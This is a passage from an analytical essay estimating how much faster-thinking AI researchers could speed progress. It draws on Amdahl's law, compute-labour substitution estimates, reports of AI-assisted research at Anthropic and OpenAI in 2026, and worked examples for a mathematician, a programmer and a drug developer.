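We can roughly separate the effect of speed from that of extra staff. If 50 times the speed and a threefold gain from extra staff provide 150 times as much research labour, and progress becomes 20 times as fast, then progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.6. By the same rule, 50 times the speed without extra staff would make progress about 10 times as fast, and 17 times the speed would make it about five times as fast. These figures are still too high for our thinker, because the calculation attributes the whole gain to speed and extra staff, when some of it would come from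 the fast company's better researchers.

Amdahl's law allows an overall gain of 20 only if waiting takes up less than 5 percent of the normal company's calendar, or about 18 days a year, unless the fast team also manages with fewer or shorter experiments. The table leaves out this difficulty. A team thinking at 50 times human speed would wait more than four subjective years for a training run that has to take a month, but the table's fast company could finish it in one month of its 50 years. Greenblatt and Lifland point out this advantage and ask readers to ignore it.

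They are also more cautious about AI as a whole. Even if research on algorithms went more than 20 times as fast, they would expect AI to make at least three years' progress in one year. Better algorithms are only one source of that progress, and further improvements to them may soon become harder to find.

### Where the two steps may differ

Greenblatt and Lifland concede that the slow company might lose more than the fast company gains. People need time to start a project and to switch between tasks, so a year is probably worth more than 50 separate weeks. Fifty years may also be worth more than 50 separate years, but they expect the loss from splitting up the time to be worse for a team with only a week. The best researchers may also matter more than typical ones. The slow company loses its best people, while the fast company mainly gains more people like those the normal company already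 has.

A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that companies have adapted their methods to the amount of computing they have per researcher. If a slow company suddenly appeared today, each researcher would have 625,000 chips and no established way to use them, and the company could not complete a normal training run in a week. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have automated much more of its work and spread its training runs over more chips. It would lose less than the thought experiment suggests, so a sped-up company should gain less too. The commenter could not guess how much the adapted slow company would achieve.

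The most important concession is about the balance between labour and computing. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farmer, whose harvest would be far smaller with a hundredth of the water but hardly larger with a hundred times as much.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to computing, a company that minimises its costs will increase its computing per researcher by σ percent. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour speeds up progress less and less until it has almost no effect. When σ is 0, extra labour is useless without more computing.

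A standard formula turns σ into predictions. It combines computing *K* and labour *L*, both set to 1 for the normal company, into research effort:

effort = (½*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Giving both inputs a weight of one half is my simplification. With the computing fixed, the formula predicts:

| Elasticity σ | Effort left with a fiftieth of the labour | Gain with 50 times the labour |
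|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 16 times |
| 1 | 14% | 7.1 times |
| 0.5 | 4% | 2.0 times |
| 0 | 2% | none |

(The figures for σ of 1 and 0 are the formula's limiting values.) The loss and the gain match only when σ is 1. In the table, the more a company loses from having less labour, the less it gains from having more. So if this formula is right, believing that the slow company would be crippled is no reason to expect a large gain for the fast one, and may even be a reason to expect a small one.

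Greenblatt and Lifland reply that today's balance isn't special. Computing for AI research grew by more than seven orders of magnitude between AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network of 2012, and 2025, and it remained useful throughout. They also imagine aliens 50 times slower than people and ask how much the aliens would gain by becoming as fast as us. If we can't tell whether our position is like theirs, we should treat the two speedups as equally valuable. But at a σ of 0.5, the aliens would multiply their effort about 25-fold by reaching our speed, while we would only double ours by becoming 50 times faster. The alien example is a reason to be unsure which case we are in, and only measurement can settle it.

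### Whether large experiments set the pace

Critics of the reply about AlexNet argue that the relevant measure is the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest model, because progress depends on it. The largest models have grown along with the supply of computing, so that number may hardly have changed since AlexNet. If so, the history would not be evidence about whether clever people can make progress without such experiments.

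In the discussion under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a defender of the comparison answered that researchers can learn from smaller experiments. A fast company could also aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. Making the final training run 1,000 times smaller would give up a little over four years of progress in algorithms, which a very fast team might recover. A critic asked whether anyone could have developed reasoning models through experiments on GPT-2, a 2019 language model. If the small model is too weak to reason, even well-designed experiments on it provide no information.

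Another commenter said that many ideas work on small models but fail on large ones, and guessed that companies usually test a new method at a scale at least a hundredth of the final one. The defender replied that a strong version of this view would make all algorithmic progress so far irrelevant to powerful future AI, at least if training that AI took 10 to 100 times as much computing as the largest models of the time. Yet developers still use several methods first tested on much smaller models, including the transformer, the design behind most language models. Both sides are probably partly right, since some discoveries carry over to larger models and others appear only in them.

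Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If the companies responded by greatly increasing their computing per employee, computing and researchers were probably good substitutes.

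In the baseline model, the estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes computing and labour strong substitutes. When Whitfill and Wu replaced total research computing with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without more large experiments. The same data therefore support opposite answers, depending on whether we think research progress requires near-frontier experiments.

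The data are also thin, with 27 observations, one per company per year, and employee numbers that include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. This does no harm if the true ratio was different but constant. If the ratio changed, the estimate based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong, because the assumption fixes the number of those experiments in advance. Even the baseline result depends on how they calculated the price of computing. An alternative method lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the dividing line of 1 but too close to it to tell which side is correct.

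*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes the estimates as inconclusive. AI researchers also disagree about how serious the limit is. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that computing came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews. Some participants thought engineers could overcome it by building more, while others saw physical limits that might prevent explosive growth.

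Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which AI companies give teams random amounts of labour and computing, perhaps replacing some of the people with AI agents to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

Under the formula above, doubling only the researchers raises effort by 46 percent if σ is 2 and by 33 percent if it is 0.5, and few managers could tell these apart. With 50 times the labour, however, the same two values multiply effort by about 16 and about 2. An experiment would therefore need some teams with far more labour than usual, or far less computing, to be informative about a very fast workforce.

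Even if labour cannot replace large experiments, a fast team, like Hutter's sped-up agent, could think much longer about each result before choosing the next experiment. One commenter on the three companies suspected that so much planning would bring poor returns, but nobody in the discussion had measured them.

### What Anthropic's own pace can show

In *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close human direction. About 30,000 agents were working at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform.

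Despite this, Anthropic concluded in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. This is evidence against estimating progress from the number of agents or the amount of code they write. As with OpenAI's agent-workdays, we don't know how much useful work each agent does. If 30,000 agents had matched 30,000 good researchers, the effect would probably have been much larger, even with a low λ.

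It is weaker evidence about a workforce like the fast company's. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured, so people still had to direct and check its work. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the main constraint at Anthropic. If people must do a quarter of the work at their usual pace, the whole job can go at most four times as fast, however many agents do the rest.

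*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways this limit could rise. The same computing power could yield more AI research labour, or the share of tasks that only people can do could shrink. If those tasks hold research back, faster agents add little, but more capable ones could add a lot. Our thinker already has a professional's skill at every step, so it would not need people for those tasks. A lack of dramatic acceleration in 2026 therefore doesn't rule out a large gain from such thinkers. The gain could just as well be small, because computing power might become the limit as soon as research stopped depending on people.

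Individual employees' reports suggest much larger effects than the company's assessment. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. They also note that when people do their own tasks faster, research output rises by a smaller factor, because labour is only one of its inputs. At a σ of 0.5 in the formula above, four times the labour raises research effort by only 60 percent. So the engineers could be right about their own work even if the company sees no dramatic acceleration.

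Anthropic was also judging itself. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by the research organisation METR, examines the company's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The review cites research showing that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to surveys like the one Anthropic had used. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The July assessment covered a newer model, so these criticisms may not fully apply to it. An outside evaluator could test the claim more directly by timing similar projects with and without agents, on the same computing budget, until each result had passed an independent check.

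## Worked estimates for a mathematician, a programmer and a drug developer

Nobody has run a test like that on the kind of thinker the claim describes, so for now we have to combine the separate estimates by hand. The hours factor *h* lies between 1.5 and 4.4. Its working value of 2.9 compares a thinker that never stops with a rival who works long weeks. The motive factor *m* lies between 0.8 and 1.4, with a working value of 1.1. For mathematics we use a narrower range around 1, because rivals would seldom beat a very fast mathematician to a result.

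Each estimate uses speed factors of 10 and 100. The low column combines all the low values and the high column combines all the high ones, so the true figure probably lies between them.

### The mathematician

An able mathematician who solves a problem in two years spends hardly any of that time waiting for the outside world. With the working values, the fast thinker would prove the same result in 25 days at a speed factor of 10, and in two and a half days at 100. But other mathematicians can't rely on the proof until someone has checked it, and in 2026 AI companies produced a great many proofs that needed checking.

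On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results, from an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports. If every failure took as much computing as a success, the total would be about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result.

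The model may be much more skilled than a human professional in some areas, so we can't infer from these results what speed alone would achieve. They are much better evidence of how long checking takes.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because a sign error had ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked through thirty manuscripts close to his own field, thought seven of them relevant, and found that only one had a machine-checked proof.

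Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* counted machine-checked proofs in the Lean language for about a third of the results. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the repository's own figure as about 42 percent of the main results. OpenAI had promised to keep adding proofs, which may explain the difference, though the two counts may also measure different things. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

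Experts have worked through at least one major result by hand, a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. By 19 October, number theorists had unpacked the proof and found that it combined known ideas in a surprising way, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 22 October, one of them, Alexander Dunn, said he believed one of the two manuscripts on the result was correct, though he was still reviewing it. In *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, kwnorton found no completed journal review of either manuscript by 29 October.

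Someone still has to confirm that the code in a Lean proof states the intended problem. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists compared the Lean code with the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They added that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit rejects claims that the result solves half of the prize problem.

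A Cambridge team found a related defect in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof's Lean code did not match the accompanying paper, although the team's leader thinks the code probably does contain a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

When everyone already agrees on the formal statement, checking can be much faster. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians had run it through several proof-checking programs by the next day. Without such tools, checking can take far longer than the work itself. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof about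 sums of three primes, but it was not formally verified until November 2026.

The estimate therefore allows one day for checking by machine, two weeks by experts, and a year by a journal's referees. The year is an assumption, and many papers take more or less time.

| | Low | Working | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours factor *h* | 1.5 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Motive factor *m* | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Thinking gain *k* at *s* = 10 | 13.5 | 29 | 48 |
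| Thinking gain *k* at *s* = 100 | 135 | 290 | 484 |
| Time for checking | 1 year | 2 weeks | 1 day |
| Thinking share *p* | 0.667 | 0.981 | 0.9986 |
| Overall gain at *s* = 10 | 2.6 | 19 | 45 |
| Overall gain at *s* = 100 | 3.0 | 45 | 291 |

With the working values, a project of two years and two weeks takes 39 days at the lower speed and 16.5 days at the higher one. At the higher speed, checking takes 14 of those days.

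Writing the proof in Lean adds work. OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 formalising and verifying the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. At that ratio, about a fifth, the fast thinker would need an extra half a day on top of its two and a half days. Some proofs need far more work, like the 18-page Erdős proof that grew to 1.2 million lines when formalised.

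The thinker could also keep working while it waited. At a *k* of 290, it could do 11 years of further work in two weeks, but all of that work would be at risk if it relied on a proof that turned out to be wrong. The sign error that spread through three of OpenAI's manuscripts is a small example.

The wait is longer still if the aim is for other people to understand the proof. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof that OpenAI released of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems are hard even to solve approximately. The proof has a Lean certificate, but a day after the release, apparently nobody had understood it. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years and could not read the paper without help from an AI.

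For one hard problem, the return on more thinking is probably close to logarithmic. Across a long list of separate problems, results should grow roughly in proportion to thinking time until few problems within the thinker's reach remain. OpenAI's model produced results on fewer than one in ten of the problems it tried, counting each group of results as one problem. A second pass through the list would have to start with the problems it had failed to solve.

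### The programmer

Suppose a programmer spends 12 weeks, or 84 days, adding a large feature to an existing program. Three kinds of wait use up 24 of those days:

- Colleagues review eight changes that each depend on the one before, and every review takes a day.
- The program's automatic tests run 100 times at half an hour each, which comes to about two days.
- A small group of users tries the feature for two weeks before everyone gets it.

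The thinking share is then 60 days out of 84, or 0.71. One day per review is not especially slow. At the company He and colleagues studied, nine in ten changes took less than about three days even at the worst point of 2025.

We inferred the low value for *p*, 0.36, from GitHub's figures on commits and releases, and it may be too low for work done by today's agents. The high value fits a job like rewriting Bun, which already had tests for the new code to pass. If such a job needs two days of tests, one day of review and no trial with users, thinking takes up 60 of its 63 days.

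| | Low | Working | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours factor *h* | 1.5 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Motive factor *m* | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Thinking gain *k* at *s* = 10 | 12 | 32 | 62 |
| Thinking gain *k* at *s* = 100 | 120 | 319 | 616 |
| Thinking share *p* | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Overall gain at *s* = 10 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 16 |
| Overall gain at *s* = 100 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 20 |

In the working case, the feature takes 26 days at a speed factor of 10 and 24 days at 100. At the higher speed, the thinking takes four and a half hours and the automatic tests take 11 times as long. The human programmer barely noticed these tests because they ran over lunch or overnight. A company employing the faster programmer would do better to buy faster test machines than to speed the programmer up further.

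The trial with users is the longest wait. Without it, the project would take about ten days instead of 70, making it nearly seven times faster. But some faults appear only when people use a program in ways its author did not expect, and a company that skips the trial will find them after it has released the program to all its customers.

The programmer's gains should be nearly proportional to speed when fixing a list of known faults, but should level off when building a single feature, which is finished once it works. Gains from software as a whole may also level off if users don't have time for more of it, as the flat number of ratings for new phone apps suggests.

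### The drug developer

Before selling a new drug, a company has to test it in the laboratory and in animals, then in three phases of trials with people. Phase 1 mostly checks safety in a small group. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator then reviews the results.

The general guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives typical lengths for each phase. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2019) gives median phase lengths calculated from a large database of trials. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) instead gives the average time from the start of one phase to the start of the next step, for 106 drugs from ten companies.

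| Phase | FDA's guide | Median length of a trial | Average time until the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several months | 1.6 years | 19.8 months |
| 2 | Several months to 2 years | 2.9 years | 30.3 months |
| 3 | 1 to 4 years | 3.8 years | 30.7 months |

Companies often begin the next step before every trial in the current phase has ended, so the last column is a better estimate of elapsed time than the medians are. DiMasi and colleagues also found an average of 31.2 months between first making a compound and first testing it in people, and 16 months between applying for approval and getting it. The whole path adds up to 128 months, or 10.7 years.

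These studies don't separate thinking from waiting, so the split below is a rough guess. "Biology" covers the time it takes for cells to grow, animals to age and patients to respond to treatment. "Other people" covers recruiting patients, signing contracts with hospitals, and waiting for ethics committees, company boards and regulators.

| Stage | Months | Thinking | Biology | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
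| Laboratory and animals | 31.2 | 10 | 15 | 6.2 |
| Phase 1 | 19.8 | 4 | 9 | 6.8 |
| Phase 2 | 30.3 | 4 | 15 | 11.3 |
| Phase 3 | 30.7 | 3 | 18 | 9.7 |
| Review by the regulator | 16.0 | 2 | 0 | 14.0 |
| Total | 128 | 23 | 57 | 48 |

Thinking takes up 23 of the 128 months, so *p* is 0.18. It could be as low as 0.1 for a slow disease such as Alzheimer's, where doctors have to follow patients for years, and perhaps 0.3 for an infection that clears up in a week.

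| | Low | Working | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours factor *h* | 1.5 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Motive factor *m* | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Thinking gain *k* at *s* = 10 | 12 | 32 | 62 |
| Thinking gain *k* at *s* = 100 | 120 | 319 | 616 |
| Thinking share *p* | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| Overall gain at *s* = 10 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.42 |
| Overall gain at *s* = 100 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.43 |

If the developer thinks 10 or 100 times as fast as a person, the drug reaches patients after 8.8 years instead of 10.7. The higher speed brings the date forward by less than three weeks compared with the lower one.

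People can shorten one of the two kinds of waiting, the time spent on recruitment, contracts and reviews. If these took no time, the path would shrink to 57 months plus a little thinking time, and the overall gain would be about 2.2. The first Covid-19 vaccines show that some of this waiting can be removed. Pfizer and BioNTech started their main trial on 27 July 2020, applied for emergency authorisation on 20 November and received it on 11 December. Biology accounted for most of the time between the start of the trial and the application, because the two doses were three weeks apart and the FDA wanted a median of two months' follow-up after the second. But the virus was infecting so many people that the trial produced a result quickly, more than 40,000 people volunteered, and the vaccine could be used under emergency authorisation before its full approval the following August. A drug meant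 to prevent heart attacks over ten years would have none of these advantages.

Extra thinking might help more in choosing which drugs to test. DiMasi and colleagues estimate that only about 12 percent of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market. If longer thought before phase 1 doubled that share, the same number of trials would yield twice as many useful drugs, though none of them would arrive sooner. For any single trial, the benefit of more thinking levels off early, because even the best analysis can't extract more information than the patients' results contain.

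### Which input moves the answer most

The next table starts from the working values at a speed factor of 100 and changes one input at a time to each worker's low and high values.

| Input changed | Mathematician | Programmer | Drug developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 3.5 | 1.22 |
| Hours factor, low to high | 39 to 48 | 3.4 to 3.5 | 1.22 |
| Motive factor, low to high | 44 to 46 | 3.5 | 1.22 |
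| Speed factor of 10 instead of 100 | 19 | 3.2 | 1.21 |
| Thinking share, low to high | 3.0 to 208 | 1.6 to 20 | 1.1 to 1.4 |

The share of the work that is thinking matters most for all three. Speed matters a good deal only for the mathematician. Sleep and status barely change any of the results, though they would matter more at a lower speed. If the mathematician thought only at human speed, *k* would be the product of *h* and *m*, and most of the advantage would come from never sleeping.

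### What the forecasts assume

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, constraints imposed by people, and the laws of physics. He expects intelligence to get around most of these limits over time, but not to remove them.

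In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse expect something similar for technology in general, with about a century of progress in a decade.

We can turn Amdahl's law round to find the thinking share that each forecast would need if it relied on speed alone. For an overall gain of *G*, the share is

*p* = (1 − 1/*G*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

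| Forecast | Gain *G* | *p* needed at *k* = 32 | *p* needed at *k* = 319 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, most cautious reading (50 years in 10) | 5 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Amodei, central reading (50 in 5, or 100 in 10) | 10 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Amodei, boldest reading (100 years in 5) | 20 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse (100 years in 10) | 10 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

A drug developer with a *p* of 0.18 is far from any of these. Developing a single drug ten times as fast would mean going from first synthesis to approval in 13 months, less than the regulator's review alone now takes on average.

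That comparison is somewhat unfair to Amodei, because he is predicting the rate of discovery, and many discoveries can proceed in parallel. He also describes millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. His forecast therefore relies on numbers and intelligence as well as speed, and it could be right even if speed alone achieved little.

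More workers would still have to wait for their first results. Suppose that drugs already in development keep arriving at the normal rate, and that each new one takes 8.8 years. In a ten-year period, the new drugs would arrive only in the last 15 months. To bring the total to a century's worth of approvals, they would have to arrive at about 74 times the normal rate, and the trials would need correspondingly more patients. If other people's decisions took no time, each drug would take under five years and the required rate would fall to about 18 times normal. Approved drugs are only one measure of progress in biology, but Amodei also predicts cures, which would have to go through trials.

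Amodei recognises this kind of delay. He writes that he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both require a gain of at least 100, so Amdahl's law alone can't explain why he treats them differently. The difference is that some experiments have to finish before anything can build on them. If the first useful results took a year, they would use up all the time in the one-year forecast, but only a tenth of the time in a ten-year forecast.

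His later writing puts even more weight on the number of thinkers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, who can take ten cognitive actions for each one that other people take. That speed is at the bottom of his earlier range, and nearly all the rest of their advantage comes from the population's size and talent.

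MacAskill and Moorhouse rely mainly on adding workers. They report that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, and estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. With more workers, the losses from working in parallel matter more than the thinking share. If λ is 0.7, ten times the research output takes 27 times the workforce, and if λ is 0.4, it takes 316 times. AI could supply either increase if its growth continued long enough, but a factor of 316 takes more than twice as many doublings as a hoped-for tenfold increase. Laboratories, patients and test equipment would have to grow too.
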